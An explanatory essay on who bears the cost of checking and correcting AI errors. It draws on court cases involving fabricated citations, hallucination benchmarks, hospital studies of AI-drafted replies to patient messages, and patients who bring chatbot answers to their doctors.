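# Who does the work of correcting AI errors, and who pays for it

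## What cleanup costs are and how they reach other people

When an AI system gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action, a person has to notice the mistake and correct it. Often that person neither chose the system nor gained anything from it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York court case between a passenger and an airline, the passenger's lawyers submitted court decisions and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. Asking a chatbot for supporting cases takes minutes and might save a lawyer an hour of research. Establishing that a decision does not exist can easily take longer, because a search that finds nothing may only mean that the searcher looked in the wrong place. The airline's lawyers had to do that searching. The judge then had to issue orders questioning whether the cases existed, and even after that the passenger's lawyers continued to defend them. In the ruling, the judge wrote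 that the opposing party "wastes time and money in exposing the deception" and that the court loses time it owed to other work.

Those losses are cleanup costs, the time and money people spend finding, checking, correcting and undoing wrong AI output after someone has used or sent it. The lawyer who used ChatGPT was the deployer, the person or organisation that decides to use an AI system for a task. OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, was the developer. The airline's lawyers and the judge were downstream professionals, people who have to deal with errors in AI output that they receive at work but did not choose to produce.

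*AI Debt* (2026) borrows its vocabulary from software engineering, where "technical debt" means shortcuts that make later work harder. The article compares a piece of unchecked AI output to a loan, with a principal, an interest rate and a debtor, and says that someone other than the debtor often has to repay it. It lists judges, teachers, reviewers, managers, clients, colleagues and administrative staff among those who do.

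### The four parts of a cleanup cost

Checking means finding out whether an output is right. Rework means correcting an output found to be wrong, or redoing it from scratch. If other people have already acted on the output, someone may also have to undo the consequences. For example, a lawyer may have to withdraw a motion, or a shop may have to refund a customer whom its chatbot misinformed. The remaining part is the harm that missed errors cause later.

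Errors that nobody catches are the hardest to see in a record of hours spent on cleanup. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court issued an order citing fictitious decisions, which came to light only when the wife appealed. The husband's lawyer then asked the appeals court for attorney's fees, citing another fictitious case. In an opinion excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the appeals judges made no finding as to "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order. AI is the likely source, though nobody has established that. A timesheet of work on the error would have shown no hours until the appeal, although the order was already in force against one of the parties.

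Much of the cost of cleanup comes from checking, because a fluent wrong answer looks like a right one. Readers can reject garbled text at a glance, but to catch a fluent error they have to consult another source, such as a law database or a patient's chart. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of factual recall for language models, gives the example of a question about how much heat a short ton of coal coke yields, in millions of British thermal units (Btu). The right answer is 24.8, and the sample wrong answer is "28.0 million Btu per short ton". Nothing in the wrong answer shows that it is wrong, and if anything, the units make it look more careful than the right one.

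Readers also can no longer rely on sloppy writing as a rough warning of factual errors. People who are careless with facts are often careless with spelling too, but a language model writes clean prose whether or not its facts are right. The person who asked for the output may also be poorly placed to catch mistakes, because people do not usually look for faults in an answer they were hoping for. The New York State Bar Association observes in *Beyond the Mirage* that AI fictions in legal research often favour the user who supplied the query.

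Trained readers do miss such errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his appeal briefs, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison law blog (2025), the court found that the opposing lawyers appeared to have learned of the problem only when the court raised it. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that even lawyers paid to oppose a brief can miss fabrications in nearly all of its quotations.

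Correct output also takes time to check. In the same brief, two of the 23 quotations were genuine, and an opponent who wanted to know which two would have had to look up all 23. In most settings, errors are the minority. If one answer in twenty is wrong and nothing marks it out, the reader has to check all twenty to be sure of finding it, and nineteen of those checks find no error. Better accuracy therefore reduces rework much faster than it reduces checking. At one error in two hundred, a reader who needs to be certain still has to check every answer. Most readers will have stopped checking long before accuracy reaches that level, and they will miss the few errors that remain.

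### Where the cost lands

Sometimes an AI error makes extra work only for the user. An analyst builds a table on a wrong figure from a chatbot, discovers the mistake the next morning and rebuilds it. The analyst benefits from the tool but also loses time to its errors, and will presumably use it less, or more warily, if this happens often.

Suppose instead that the analyst sends the table to a manager, who spends an afternoon working out why the totals look odd. The analyst saved time and the manager lost it, but the same employer pays both salaries, so this is a transfer within the organisation and the employer bears the whole cost. The employer may not know this, because the bill for the AI tool does not include the manager's afternoon, and the analyst, who did not have to do the repair, has no particular reason to mention it. If the manager does the repair unpaid, at home in the evening,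 the cost falls on the manager instead of the employer.

The cost can also fall on someone outside the organisation, as it did on the airline and the court in *Mata*. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the decision that caused it and is not included in the price the decision-maker pays. A client who knowingly accepts AI-drafted work for a lower fee, and expects to check it, also bears a cost, but the lower fee compensates for it, so it is not an externality in the way the cost to the airline was, since the airline received no such discount.

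When cleanup falls on other people, an externality, the deployer doesn't get the feedback that made the analyst wary. Deployers weigh the time AI saves them against the price of the tool and the errors that come back to them, but they don't count the hours strangers spend on cleanup. A deployer can therefore calculate correctly and still use AI where it increases the total hours everyone spends. This can happen without carelessness or bad faith, although both make it worse.

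*AI Debt* calls all of these costs "rework externalities", listing colleagues and managers alongside judges and clients. That is reasonable for describing who feels the burden, but it obscures who can do something about it. An employer that loses money when its staff pass cleanup work to each other has the motive and the authority to stop it. The airline's lawyers had no authority over the other side's use of ChatGPT, and outsiders like them depend on a contract, a rule or a court to make the deployer bear the cost.

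### Confident errors in current models

Confident errors persist in the strongest current models, though to very different degrees. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the recall test that supplied the coal coke example, now in version 1.1. Jackson and colleagues designed the test to cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Each model is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than answering wrongly. The firm then takes the questions that the model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none.

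That share was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which can be misread as the share of all questions a model gets wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% applies only to the questions it didn't answer correctly, and its accuracy is the second-highest of any model on the test. The number of wrong answers per hundred questions is more useful to someone downstream, and it can be roughly calculated from the published scores. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, answers 79% of the questions correctly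 and has a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, so about 12 in a hundred are wrong. Gemini 4 Argon answers 48% correctly, and its 4% hallucination rate works out to about 2 wrong answers in a hundred.

Fable 5.2 completes far more of the work than Argon, but it also passes on about six times as many errors to a colleague, scattered among 79 correct answers that look just like them. Argon passes on very few errors but leaves about half the questions without a full answer, so somebody has to deal with those another way. That is also a burden, but people can see which questions still need work, and they would have had to do much of that work anyway.

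Newer models are not reliably safer in this respect. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's scores on the earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But on the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59%.

The test is a limited guide to errors at work. The models answer from memory, without the search tools and documents that a workplace system would usually have. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, tried each one on leading models to keep the set hard, and warned against applying their groupings of models to easier or harder questions. In the October update, Artificial Analysis (2026) made the set harder still by removing questions that models no longer got wrong. Most questions people ask at a clinic or a help desk are easier. On the other hand,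 few office workers tell their chatbot that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one, and without that instruction a model may well guess more. The test's answers are also single facts, such as a date or a number, whereas AI at work drafts letters, writes code and issues refunds.

So 59% is not an error rate for any job, but the figures do show that a leading model will often give a wrong answer that looks like a right one, even when explicitly allowed to decline. They also show that how often this happens depends on the model, which the deployer usually chooses.

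Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six met the group's standard for an employee. But work can miss that standard by a little or a lot, and the cleanup cost depends on how long a colleague would need to bring it up to standard.

### The comparison with human work

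People also make mistakes that others have to correct. Lawyers misquoted decisions long before chatbots existed, and careful opponents looked the decisions up. Attributing all of that checking to AI would overstate the work it adds. The fair comparison is with the work the same people would have done on the same task if nobody had used AI. If a judge's clerk needs forty minutes to check an ordinary brief and an hour to check one that a chatbot helped to write, AI has added twenty minutes. If the chatbot also caught the lawyer's own mistakes and the clerk finishes in half an hour, AI has saved ten minutes.

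AI changes the kind of error as well as the number. NYSBA considers fabricated citations more likely to come from generative AI than from the human mind. This seems right, because a tired lawyer may misread a real case but seldom invents one with a docket number and quotations. Checking habits developed for human errors may not suit these new ones. A reader who assumes that the case exists and looks only for overstated holdings could miss a fabricated case.

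The volume of documents also matters, and comparing error rates leaves it out. If AI lets people write three times as many documents with the same share of errors, readers have three times as much to check. Some of those documents would never have existed without AI, so all the time spent checking them is added work. This is the best reason to accept the central claim of *AI Debt*, that organisations should measure AI adoption across a whole workflow and not only by the time each user saves.

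For many tasks, AI may well save more work than it creates, but some people can still end up worse off. If a lawyer saves ten hours with a chatbot and the opposing lawyer spends three dealing with its mistakes, together they save seven hours, but the opposing lawyer's client still has to pay for the extra three.

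## AI-drafted replies in the clinician's inbox

In a clinician's inbox, the person who checks the AI's work is also the person it is meant to help. When a health system turns on a drafting tool in its electronic record, the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who answer patients' messages see a draft reply next to many of them. The health system is the deployer. The clinicians are downstream professionals, since they did not ask for the drafts, but a good draft spares them some typing. Record systems log when a user opens a message and sends the reply, so researchers can time the work to the second. It is much harder to time a lawyer checking whether a cited case exists.

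Clinicians have little time to correct AI drafts. Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which clinicians spent 50 minutes a day in the inbox, 37% of it outside working hours. If a tool adds to that work, clinicians do some of the extra work in their own time.

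### From message to reply

Most live trials used a tool from Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many hospitals. The tool drafts replies to messages that patients send through the portal, a secure website or app linked to their record. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 test at Stanford. The OpenAI model GPT-3.5 Turbo first sorted each message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then wrote a draft using the instructions for that category, the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit.

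*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that drafts at UC San Diego usually arrived within a minute. If a draft took more than four minutes, the physician saw the message without one. Otherwise, they saw the message and the draft together and clicked either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". Replies that began as drafts carried a default note that software had written part of the message and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. At the University Medical Center in Groningen, which Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues studied, physicians had to open a draft for review before they could send it.

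A draft can take up a clinician's time even if it goes unused, because the clinician has to read at least some of it to decide whether to use it. The only trace of this checking is a longer pause before the clinician starts typing, since an ignored draft leaves no deleted text.

### Reply times in live use

At NYU Langone Health in New York, 75 health professionals worked with AI-drafted replies from October 2023 to August 2024. Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed the system's logs in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. The logs covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Clinicians started with the draft in 19.4% of the cases where the system showed one. Their median response time was 331 seconds when they did and 355 seconds when they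 wrote from scratch, a difference of 24 seconds, or about 7%.

These medians do not prove that the drafts caused the saving. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, and presumably chose good ones, on messages that were easy to answer. They might have answered those messages faster than average even without the drafts.

It is also unclear what the medians include. They differ by 6.76%, exactly the fall in "turnaround time" that Mandal and colleagues report, so they are evidently median turnaround times. But turnaround time could include checking the patient's chart or being interrupted, as well as reading and typing. In San Diego the median times for reading and writing add up to only about a minute and a half, so the NYU medians may well include more than those two tasks.

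The Groningen study timed reading and writing separately. From March to June 2024, 100 physicians sent 919 messages and started 58% of them from the draft, a far higher share than at NYU. However, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared each draft with the message sent and found that physicians had kept more than a tenth of the text in only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total. For those 227, median writing time was 74 seconds, against 88 for replies that started blank, but physicians spent longer before starting to write (53 seconds against 34). Median total time was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Replies took a median of 171 seconds when the physician opened the draft and then discarded most of it.

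In both hospitals, clinicians who wrote from scratch also had a draft on the screen. Their times may include reading and rejecting it, so neither comparison shows how long the work would have taken without the tool. Two Californian studies come closer to measuring that.

At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues compared 162 clinicians' work over five weeks in July and August 2023 with the five weeks before the tool arrived. Clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. Mean time per reply rose by 11.8 seconds, but the change varied so much between clinicians that the rise could easily have been chance. The same variation would have hidden a saving as small as the one at NYU, which averages less than five seconds a reply if clinicians there really saved 24 seconds on about a fifth of their replies.

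The San Diego study had the strongest design. In summer 2023, Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to get drafts immediately or after three weeks, and also followed 70 colleagues who had no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. In the group that started immediately, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could have been due to chance. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% fall in answering time, so it comes close to ruling out a large saving in writing time but could have missed a small one.

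One of their examples shows where the time went. A patient wrote about a knee that had improved and an elbow that still hurt. The 103-word draft suggested considering an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy. The physician had to read the whole draft but kept only the sentence about the knee, then explained that x-rays were unlikely to show much without an acute injury and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

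Any time saved may also go to staff other than clinicians. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) describes a pilot with 323 people in 13 specialties, in which using a draft saved support staff 23 seconds per message and clinicians three. Support staff probably handle more routine questions, which a model can answer without clinical judgement. A health system that reported only the average saving of 13 seconds would mislead its doctors about how much time they would save.

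### The six-second break-even

The NYU figures allow a rough estimate of how long clinicians can spend reading unused drafts before the tool stops saving them time. Out of 100 messages with drafts, clinicians used 19.4 and saved 24 seconds on each, or about 466 seconds in all. Reading each of the 80.6 unused drafts for about six seconds (466 divided by 80.6 is 5.8) would cancel that saving, and reading them for longer would mean a net loss of time.

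The six seconds that the NYU saving allows are enough to read 24 words at four words a second, an ordinary speed for silent reading, but the typical draft in Groningen had about 50. In San Diego, a 21.8% rise on a median of 26 seconds also comes to just under six seconds per message. That figure is from another hospital and covers both used and unused drafts, but it suggests that clinicians do spend about six seconds on each draft.

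If anything, the estimate is generous. If NYU's timing began when the clinician opened the message, the 355 seconds already include time spent on rejected drafts, and the work would have been faster without a draft. If timing began when the clinician clicked to reply, neither median includes time spent reading drafts before that. Either way, reading time must be subtracted from the saving on all 100 messages, which lowers the break-even to 4.7 seconds.

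Mandal and colleagues also found that the system drafted replies to every incoming message, including the 80% that never got a reply. The 19.4% seems to describe messages that clinicians answered. In that case, for every 100 answered messages, the system also drafted replies to about 400 that went unanswered. If clinicians read those drafts too, the break-even is about one second.

Clinicians who have learned to ignore the drafts lose almost nothing and gain nothing. The burden falls on those who conscientiously read each draft and then mostly write their own replies.

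Better drafts raise both the share that clinicians use and the time saved on each. If clinicians used half the drafts and saved 24 seconds each time, they could spend 24 seconds on every unused one before the saving disappeared. When NYU's staff refined the instructions to the model, use rose from 12% to 20%. Hospitals can also reduce the time lost to unused drafts by generating them only for messages where they are likely to help, which is one of the options NYU Tandon's summary lists for future systems.

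### Evidence from 2026

All these trials ran in 2023 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old. More recent studies suggest the drafts can be much better, though the time savings are still uncertain.

*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-drafted replies to 51 Mayo Clinic patient messages from early 2026 that called for clinical judgement. Six clinicians rated three drafts of each reply without knowing their source. One draft came from Epic's tool, and the other two came from systems that Mayo had built, which searched the hospital's records for relevant information before GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reply. The clinicians judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the drafts from Mayo's systems.

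An increase from 28% to 70% could change the economics of answering inbox messages, and models stronger than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are already available. But the raters estimated the editing effort, and nobody timed it. Cao and colleagues also point out that someone may still need to check the facts about the patient in a draft that needs fewer edits.

A recent evaluation, *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, was less favourable. Three clinicians graded 157 AI drafts and 157 replies from a care team. They preferred the AI drafts for empathy but the team's replies for completeness, correctness and clarity, and they marked more of the AI drafts as needing major editing.

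Autumn 2026 results from live use fit the break-even arithmetic. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a retrospective study that associated adopting a drafting tool with longer turnaround, though the article's headline links AI-drafted responses to faster replies, with no drop in after-hours work. Both findings can be true if clinicians replied faster when they used a draft and more slowly when they only looked at one. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's commentary from the same weeks, makes a similar point, possibly about the same study, that drafts across a hospital network can slow communication unless clinicians engage with them.

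The time clinicians spend editing AI drafts depends on the kind of message. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues, which found that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while edits to scheduling details took the most time in total because they were so frequent. Scheduling looks easier to fix, since a model with access to the clinic's calendar should need fewer corrections. Explanations of worrying test results will probably go on needing a clinician's attention for longer.

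*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI drafts. In the live pilots it reviewed, use was low, drafts nearly always needed editing and time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

### How much a clinician would change

Timing studies need a live system and months of logs. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth instead tried to estimate the editing load, which is how much text a person must add to or delete from a draft to reach the reply they would have written. They generated drafts with several models and compared them with clinicians' replies, but no clinician edited the drafts or sent them to patients.

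The method splits the clinician's reply into sentences. For each sentence, a small language model trained for the purpose searches the AI draft for matching content. The clinician could keep any draft text that matches. A sentence with no match is an expected addition, which the clinician would have to write. Draft text that matches nothing in the reply is an expected deletion. The model agreed with human experts 96% of the time.

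Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft supplies. The edit score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 1 for a perfect match and stays low unless both precision and recall are reasonably high. Suppose a doctor would have written four sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5, and the edit score is about 0.29.

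The commercial models worked only on a set of 100 partly synthetic messages, because the researchers did not want to send real patients' data to outside companies. Some drafts came from plain instructions. Others came from instructions that described eight themes found in good clinical replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and backup plans. The team also trained three small models that a hospital could run itself, using a method called TADPOLE that teaches a model to prefer replies that handle the themes well. These are the average scores on the synthetic set:

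| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, plain instructions | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS, with themes | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain instructions | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, plain instructions | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with themes | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
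| Three small models, plain instructions | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Three small models, TADPOLE training | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A clinician using the best drafts, which came from Gemini with themes, would delete about four fifths of the text and still write more than half of the reply. The small models did worse on 300 real messages, scoring 0.10 with plain instructions and 0.14 after TADPOLE training.

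The last row of the table compares clinicians with each other. The researchers had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and scored each one's replies as if they were drafts for another. The average was 0.24, about the same as for the best models. Clinicians choose different things to mention, so a low edit score reflects that variety as well as any errors in the draft. A score of 0.24 therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the draft is wrong.

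Clinicians also behave differently when they see a draft than when they write alone. If the draft includes something true and harmless that they would have left out, they may well keep it, but the score still counts that sentence as a deletion. The score also weights deletions and additions equally, although a person can delete a sentence in a second and may need half a minute to write one. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret their best scores, 0.25 and 0.26, as a reduction of about a quarter in clinicians' edits. That is a reasonable summary of the overlap in text, but it can't easily be converted into minutes saved.

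For the same reason, the study does not show that fixing a draft takes longer than writing a reply from scratch. Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, suggests that it may, and quotes the computer scientist Sarah Preum, who worries about doctors "playing AI janitor". But according to the release, the team had not yet studied how much time doctors spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in the release that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once clinicians edit less than 30% of the content. At 75%, he thinks they might do better to start from scratch. The study did not test these estimates.

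In the Dartmouth results, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models with plain instructions did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians, and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 19%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

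*Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, a content analysis of AI drafts in primary care, also found problems with follow-up questions. Its coders noted weaknesses in gathering information in 52 of 139 general messages and strengths in 42. A missing question is hard to fix by editing, because the reply can be wrong for the patient even when every sentence in the draft is fine.

### Errors that clinicians send on

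In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch such errors. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the warning signs of a blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

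In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in any given faulty draft. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor caught all four. Seven to nine doctors (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others must have edited it but left the error in place.

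Afterwards, 75% of the participants agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% trusted them. The researchers suggest that the mostly correct drafts made the doctors less vigilant.

The doctors in the simulation had no real patients at stake, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, perhaps more than a clinician would meet in practice. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that researchers there judged 7% of GPT-4's replies to simulated messages from cancer patients unsafe if left unedited. Biro's team also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes tired doctors would have made without AI drafts. But a doctor who writes from scratch has to form a view of the child's symptoms and can't simply accept the one in a plausible draft.

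These misses complicate the time studies, because a clinician who sends a draft without reading it properly looks efficient in the data. Logged editing time is close to zero for that clinician and for one who checked the draft carefully and found nothing to change, so the logs can't be used to tell them apart.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered common questions about cataract surgery with and without a GPT-4o draft. Answers took 52 seconds on average to write from scratch and 28 seconds with a draft, a far larger saving than in any of the hospital trials. The surgeons left 76% of the drafts unchanged, and these took about 21 seconds each. Drafts they edited took 50 seconds, about as long as writing their own, so nearly all of the saving came from the drafts they left unchanged.

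Most of those drafts were probably fine, and 21 seconds is long enough to read one. But the surgeons told Sharma and colleagues that they often left a sentence in if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have advised something else. One surgeon, who normally tells patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, did not correct a draft that said one week.

Even careful raters with time to think may disagree about whether a draft is correct. The six clinicians in the Mayo study could consult the patients' records, but their agreement on correctness was weak, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement on empathy was much higher, at 0.61. If a hospital's clinicians start editing drafts less, that alone doesn't show whether the drafts have improved or the clinicians have stopped checking them.

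Missed errors also burden people outside the inbox. A missed case of ketoacidosis first harms a child who had no part in the decision to use the tool, and later adds work for the emergency doctors who treat it.

### Less effort and a warmer tone

Clinicians often like the drafts even when they save no time. At Stanford, 73 clinicians filled in surveys before and after the pilot. Their average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their work exhaustion scores also fell. Fewer than half of the participants answered both surveys and there was no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the change. But the fall in task load is large, and correcting a text is plausibly less tiring than starting one, even if it takes just as long.

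*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with similar results, in which 72% of the primary care clinicians surveyed thought drafts could reduce their mental load, while 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox. The Indian surgeons found writing from scratch the most demanding way to work, partly because they worried about forgetting something. Their colleagues also judged the results better with AI. Raters gave a harmful rating to 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch, against 7 of those the surgeons had edited directly. So for routine questions, a draft can prevent omissions as well as introduce errors.

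Patients may benefit from the tone of AI drafts. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated AI drafts higher than health professionals' replies for empathy and communication style. The drafts were longer and harder to read, which could be a problem for patients who read poorly. One San Diego physician said the empathic tone "makes me feel better sending it", while others found it "overly nice". The longer replies in San Diego were worth some extra reading if they reassured patients who would otherwise have written again, but the San Diego study did not measure that.

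The most promising improvement is to tailor drafts to the clinician who will send them. If two good clinicians answer the same message so differently, even an accurate model can't write one draft that suits both. A draft that reflects how a particular doctor handles a refill request could score well above 0.24. Dartmouth reports that physicians who work with Burdick already save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, and he expects that better-adapted drafts "could save a busy clinician an hour or two of work a day", far more than any of the live trials found. But doctors would then routinely approve text that sounds like their own, which they may be less inclined to question.

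## Patients who bring chatbot answers to their doctors

A hospital has no say over the chatbot a patient consults before an appointment, whereas it can switch off a drafting tool that wastes its clinicians' time. The patient chose the chatbot, the company behind it has no tie to the clinic, and the clinician never agreed to check its answers. In Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI*, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says he has to spend the first ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment "talking the patient down from what GPT told them to do".

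Wachter's ten minutes are a remark, not a measurement. He loses time this way only sometimes, and he calls the wider trend "generally healthy".

### What the clinician has to do

Doctors have to find out what the chatbot said before they can correct it, and patients do not always tell them. In a survey by the booking company Zocdoc, 23% of patients said they had hidden their AI use from a doctor, and another 24% said they would. A doctor may therefore hear a patient firmly object to a treatment without learning that the objection came from a chatbot.

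Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, recommends asking patients what they typed and what came back, and treating both as part of the medical history. In Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026), he gives the example of a patient with headaches who fears brain cancer because a parent died young. The doctor can explain why this looks like a tension headache and promise a scan if the pain hasn't gone in a month. Shpiner thinks an extra ten minutes of conversation can avoid a trip to a neurologist and a CT scan. A patient that frightened would have needed the conversation anyway, so only part of the ten minutes counts as time spent correcting the chatbot.

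The doctor then has to explain why an answer that may be accurate in general is wrong for this patient, which can be harder than correcting a plain falsehood. Mary Mulcahey, a sports medicine specialist, points out that chatbots often lack the clinical context to distinguish between types of meniscus tear (torn knee cartilage) that need different treatment.

Sometimes the doctor's explanation doesn't persuade the patient. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* quotes Jason Goldman, a Florida internist whose patients have cited chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol medication. Scientific American mentions a 75-year-old Seattle man who died of a treatable leukaemia. He reportedly refused treatment because AI-generated evidence wrongly suggested he had a rare complication.

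Most clinicians seem to take on the work of checking the chatbot answers their patients bring. In a Wolters Kluwer survey, reported in *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, 56% of clinicians said they review these answers and explain how they compare with the medical evidence. Only 3% said they try to steer the conversation elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in doctors looking things up.

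### How common it is

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, and 19% had used it to explain test results or diagnoses. 29% had asked it about their physical health, and 58% of that group later followed up with a doctor or other provider. About one adult in six could have brought a chatbot's answer about a physical complaint to a clinician that year. Presumably, many of those answers were right, or the patient never mentioned them.

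The most quoted figures on clinicians come from Zocdoc's survey, which also covered 1,000 US healthcare providers in February 2026. Of these, 83% had corrected AI misinformation during visits and 63% said it added time to appointments. Pearson explains in *More than 80% of clinicians have had to correct AI-supplied misinformation* that patients use Zocdoc's booking services free and providers pay to gain patients. The company therefore benefits when people who have asked a chatbot go on to see a doctor.

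The figures also rely on providers' recollections. A provider who corrected one error all year counts the same towards the 83% as one who corrects errors every morning. Nobody timed the visits, so the 63% could include both visits that ran 30 seconds over and visits like Wachter's.

Doctors were correcting patients long before chatbots. The Physicians Foundation surveyed more than 1,000 physicians about misinformation from all sources, and 99.9% had seen a patient influenced by it in the past year, according to Medical Economics' *Medical misinformation is eroding quality of care, trust between physicians and patients* (2026). Many patients who bring chatbot answers would otherwise have brought results from a web search or something from social media. In Zocdoc's survey, 60% of providers preferred that patients use AI over Google.

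### Requests for tests

The best evidence on how chatbot advice changes a visit comes from a month-long randomised trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025 (Chen, Li and colleagues, *Directional AI Advice*, 2026). Half of the patients who booked online with participating doctors received a link to a medical chatbot. The analysis covered 11,666 completed visits.

Access to the chatbot raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from about 23%. It lowered the share with a prescription by 4.6 points, from about 87%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer made no difference to patients who didn't use the chatbot, dividing the overall effects by 0.17 gives the effects on those who did, which are about 16 points more testing and 27 points less prescribing.

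Judging by the conversation logs, the tests seem to have come from the chatbot's advice. Patients mentioned testing in 8.5% of exchanges, but the chatbot brought it up in 58% of its replies, and in 94.5% of those mentions it recommended a test without any caution. By contrast, it included a warning in 88% of its mentions of antibiotics. Chen and colleagues sent the same opening messages to six widely used models and found the same pattern.

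They attribute the extra tests to legal caution, since a developer risks blame for bad advice about drugs but pays nothing for an unnecessary test. That is plausible, though two thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, and a test is often the sensible next step for someone who doesn't have one. The trial cannot show how many of the extra tests were unnecessary. The cleanup cost of each unnecessary test includes the test itself and the doctor's time reading the result.

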